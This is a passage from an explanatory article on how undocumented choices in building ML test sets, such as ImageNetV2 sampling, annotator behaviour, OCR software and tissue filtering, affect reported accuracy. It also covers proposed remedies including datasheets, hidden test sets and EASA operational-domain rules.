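If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets would typically be half a point apart on ImageNet and about 11 points apart on pixelated pictures. A copy's ImageNet score did not reliably predict its score on the degraded pictures. Two copies gave different answers on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, although their accuracies were nearly identical. On ObjectNet they disagreed 51% of the time.

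In a medical example closer to practical use, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting values for the final stage. The training photographs came from four types of camera. The copies' scores varied more on photographs from a fifth type than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of photographs from that camera did not fully explain the difference. Two of the copies had similar calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth, a difference that their ordinary test results could not have revealed to someone choosing between them.

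On ImageNetV2, by contrast, models with the same accuracy on the old images are within about a point of each other on the new ones, so nearly all of the drop is common to them. D'Amour and colleagues treat variation between models as the sign of underspecification, and a uniform loss is not such a sign. The drop therefore comes mainly from what the description of the data leaves open, whereas the spread on pixelated pictures comes from what the training procedure leaves open. A faithful reproduction is well suited to finding gaps in the description of the data, but it can easily miss differences between models that appear only when the pictures change more, as they did when Miller and colleagues tested tumour detectors on data from a new hospital.

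### What better records could fix

One of several proposals by Recht and colleagues is that future datasets be released with all the code used to build them, because a paper can hardly list every design choice. For ImageNet, this would have preserved the algorithm that set the agreement thresholds, of which only a summary remains. The small drop on the new SQuAD questions gives the idea some support, since that team had the original code, but it is a single case. Code also cannot record human judgments, such as a student's decision that a half-hidden ship is clear enough.

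They also suggest giving annotators a standard test, such as classifying a common set of images, and publishing the results. This would help because how often an image is selected depends on the workers as well as on the image. Engstrom and colleagues' workers selected the old ImageNet images much more often than Recht and colleagues' workers had. If the original workers' answers on a few thousand common images had been available, later teams could have adjusted for the difference. The test would need many votes per image to avoid the noise that spoiled the matching in ImageNetV2.

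The third proposal is to keep an extra test set hidden for several years. If A_old, A_hidden and A_new are a model's accuracies on the old, hidden and reproduced test sets, then

A_old − A_new = (A_old − A_hidden) + (A_hidden − A_new).

The first bracket would measure adaptive overfitting directly, because the old and hidden sets come from the same collection. With 10,000 images in each and an accuracy of 80%, its margin of error would be about 1.1 points. The second bracket would isolate the difference between the data distributions. But a hidden set alone cannot be used to measure how much a score depends on undocumented decisions, because the same people made the same decisions for both sets. A better way to measure that, also suggested by Recht and colleagues, is to build several versions of a test set with different annotation procedures and see how far the scores spread.

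The best-known proposal for written records is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) described in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They took the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a document on its characteristics and recommended uses. Their questions for a dataset's creators include when and how the data were collected, how they were sampled from any larger set, who did the work and what they were paid, and whether the raw data were kept. One aim is to let others reconstruct a dataset without access to it.

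Datasheets for the ImageNetV2 versions would be almost identical except for the sampling rule. A creator who described that rule as "ten images per class that most workers approved" would have answered truthfully but omitted the details behind a 14-point difference in accuracy. Gebru and colleagues say that their questions are not meant to be complete, and that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains or that it measures what its creators intended.

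Many records lack even basic information. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets for such information. The table gives the percentage of datasets whose page included each item.

| Information | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks that people have used the data for | 95 |
| How the creators acquired the data | 53 |
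| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 39 |
| When they collected it | 19 |
| Who collected it and for what pay | 8 |
| Other ways they could have sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 2 |

The gaps are largest for the collection and labelling steps, which mattered so much in the image reproductions. Rondina and colleagues excluded research papers, which may contain some of the missing details, because they wanted to know what a user sees when downloading the data. They also recorded only whether an item was present, not whether it was correct or detailed enough to repeat the step.

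Even a simple written fact can be wrong. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) examined a Japanese financial benchmark whose documentation reports 94 examples, while the released file has 253. It recommends publishing a list of every row and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that registries refuse any training dataset without a datasheet. Such a rule would fill many of the blanks in the table above, but a registry cannot easily check whether the answers are sufficient.

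Recent audits also show that accuracy can depend on unrecorded steps. RVL-CDIP contains only images of documents, so anyone testing a model that reads text must first choose software to extract the words. Larson and Leach found that this choice changes accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points. Scores for such models are therefore not comparable across papers, even though every paper used the same test set.

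The tissue-slide study by Moutselos and Maglogiannis gives a more extreme example. A detector has to ignore the empty glass around the tissue, but the published description of the method does not say how. Moutselos and Maglogiannis used a common kind of filter based on colour and brightness. Blur makes tissue paler and less colourful, and therefore more like glass, so the filter excluded 41% of the blurred area from scoring, compared with 3% of the area with air bubbles. The system found 89% of the remaining blurred area, but only 53% of all the blurred area. Two teams could follow the same description and report either number. The exact size of the gap is specific to this benchmark, where a single slide contained more than half of the blurred area.

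Researchers can check each step that a description leaves out, without running an experiment, by naming the property the step depends on and asking whether the thing being measured changes that property. ImageNet's voting step would have failed this check because it keeps pictures in which people readily recognise the object, and the benchmark measures whether models recognise it. The organisers could have predicted that the voting threshold would affect scores, though not by how much.

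### Written conditions of use

Regulators face a similar problem when they ask a manufacturer to state where a model works. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects evidence that an AI system performs safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", the conditions in which the manufacturer says it will operate. The agency also expects controls on how the manufacturer collects, selects and labels data. The machine-learning component has its own list of operating conditions, called an operational design domain.

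These rules are still being developed. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that EASA put general technical guidance out for consultation and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), developers have no further official guidance on how to define the operating conditions, so the paper proposes a table format for them.

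A written domain is useful when someone can name and check the condition that matters. For example, the eye-disease network's developers could list the four camera types in its training data, and a clinic could refuse to use it with a fifth. Testers could also use the list to decide which photographs to collect, and it would be clear who was responsible if a clinic ignored it.

A list of conditions describing a model's intended inputs cannot guarantee the same accuracy on every set of inputs that meets them. Suppose PNASNet's developers had said the network was meant for Flickr photographs from 2012 to 2014, with no drawings, each showing one of a thousand objects that most people can identify. They could have tested it on TopImages and truthfully reported 84% accuracy. A customer whose pictures resembled MatchedFrequency would have met every condition but got 72%. Another condition would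 help only if someone knew what it should be, and attempts to describe how the new images differ from the old have not produced a condition that accounts for the drop.

A model with 99% accuracy over the whole domain could still fail every time in a condition that makes up 1% of it. Testers can look for such failures in conditions on the list, but they have no reason to sort their results by a property that nobody has thought of. The main safeguard against failures linked to such properties is to keep measuring accuracy on fresh inputs after the system is in use, and EASA requires performance monitoring.
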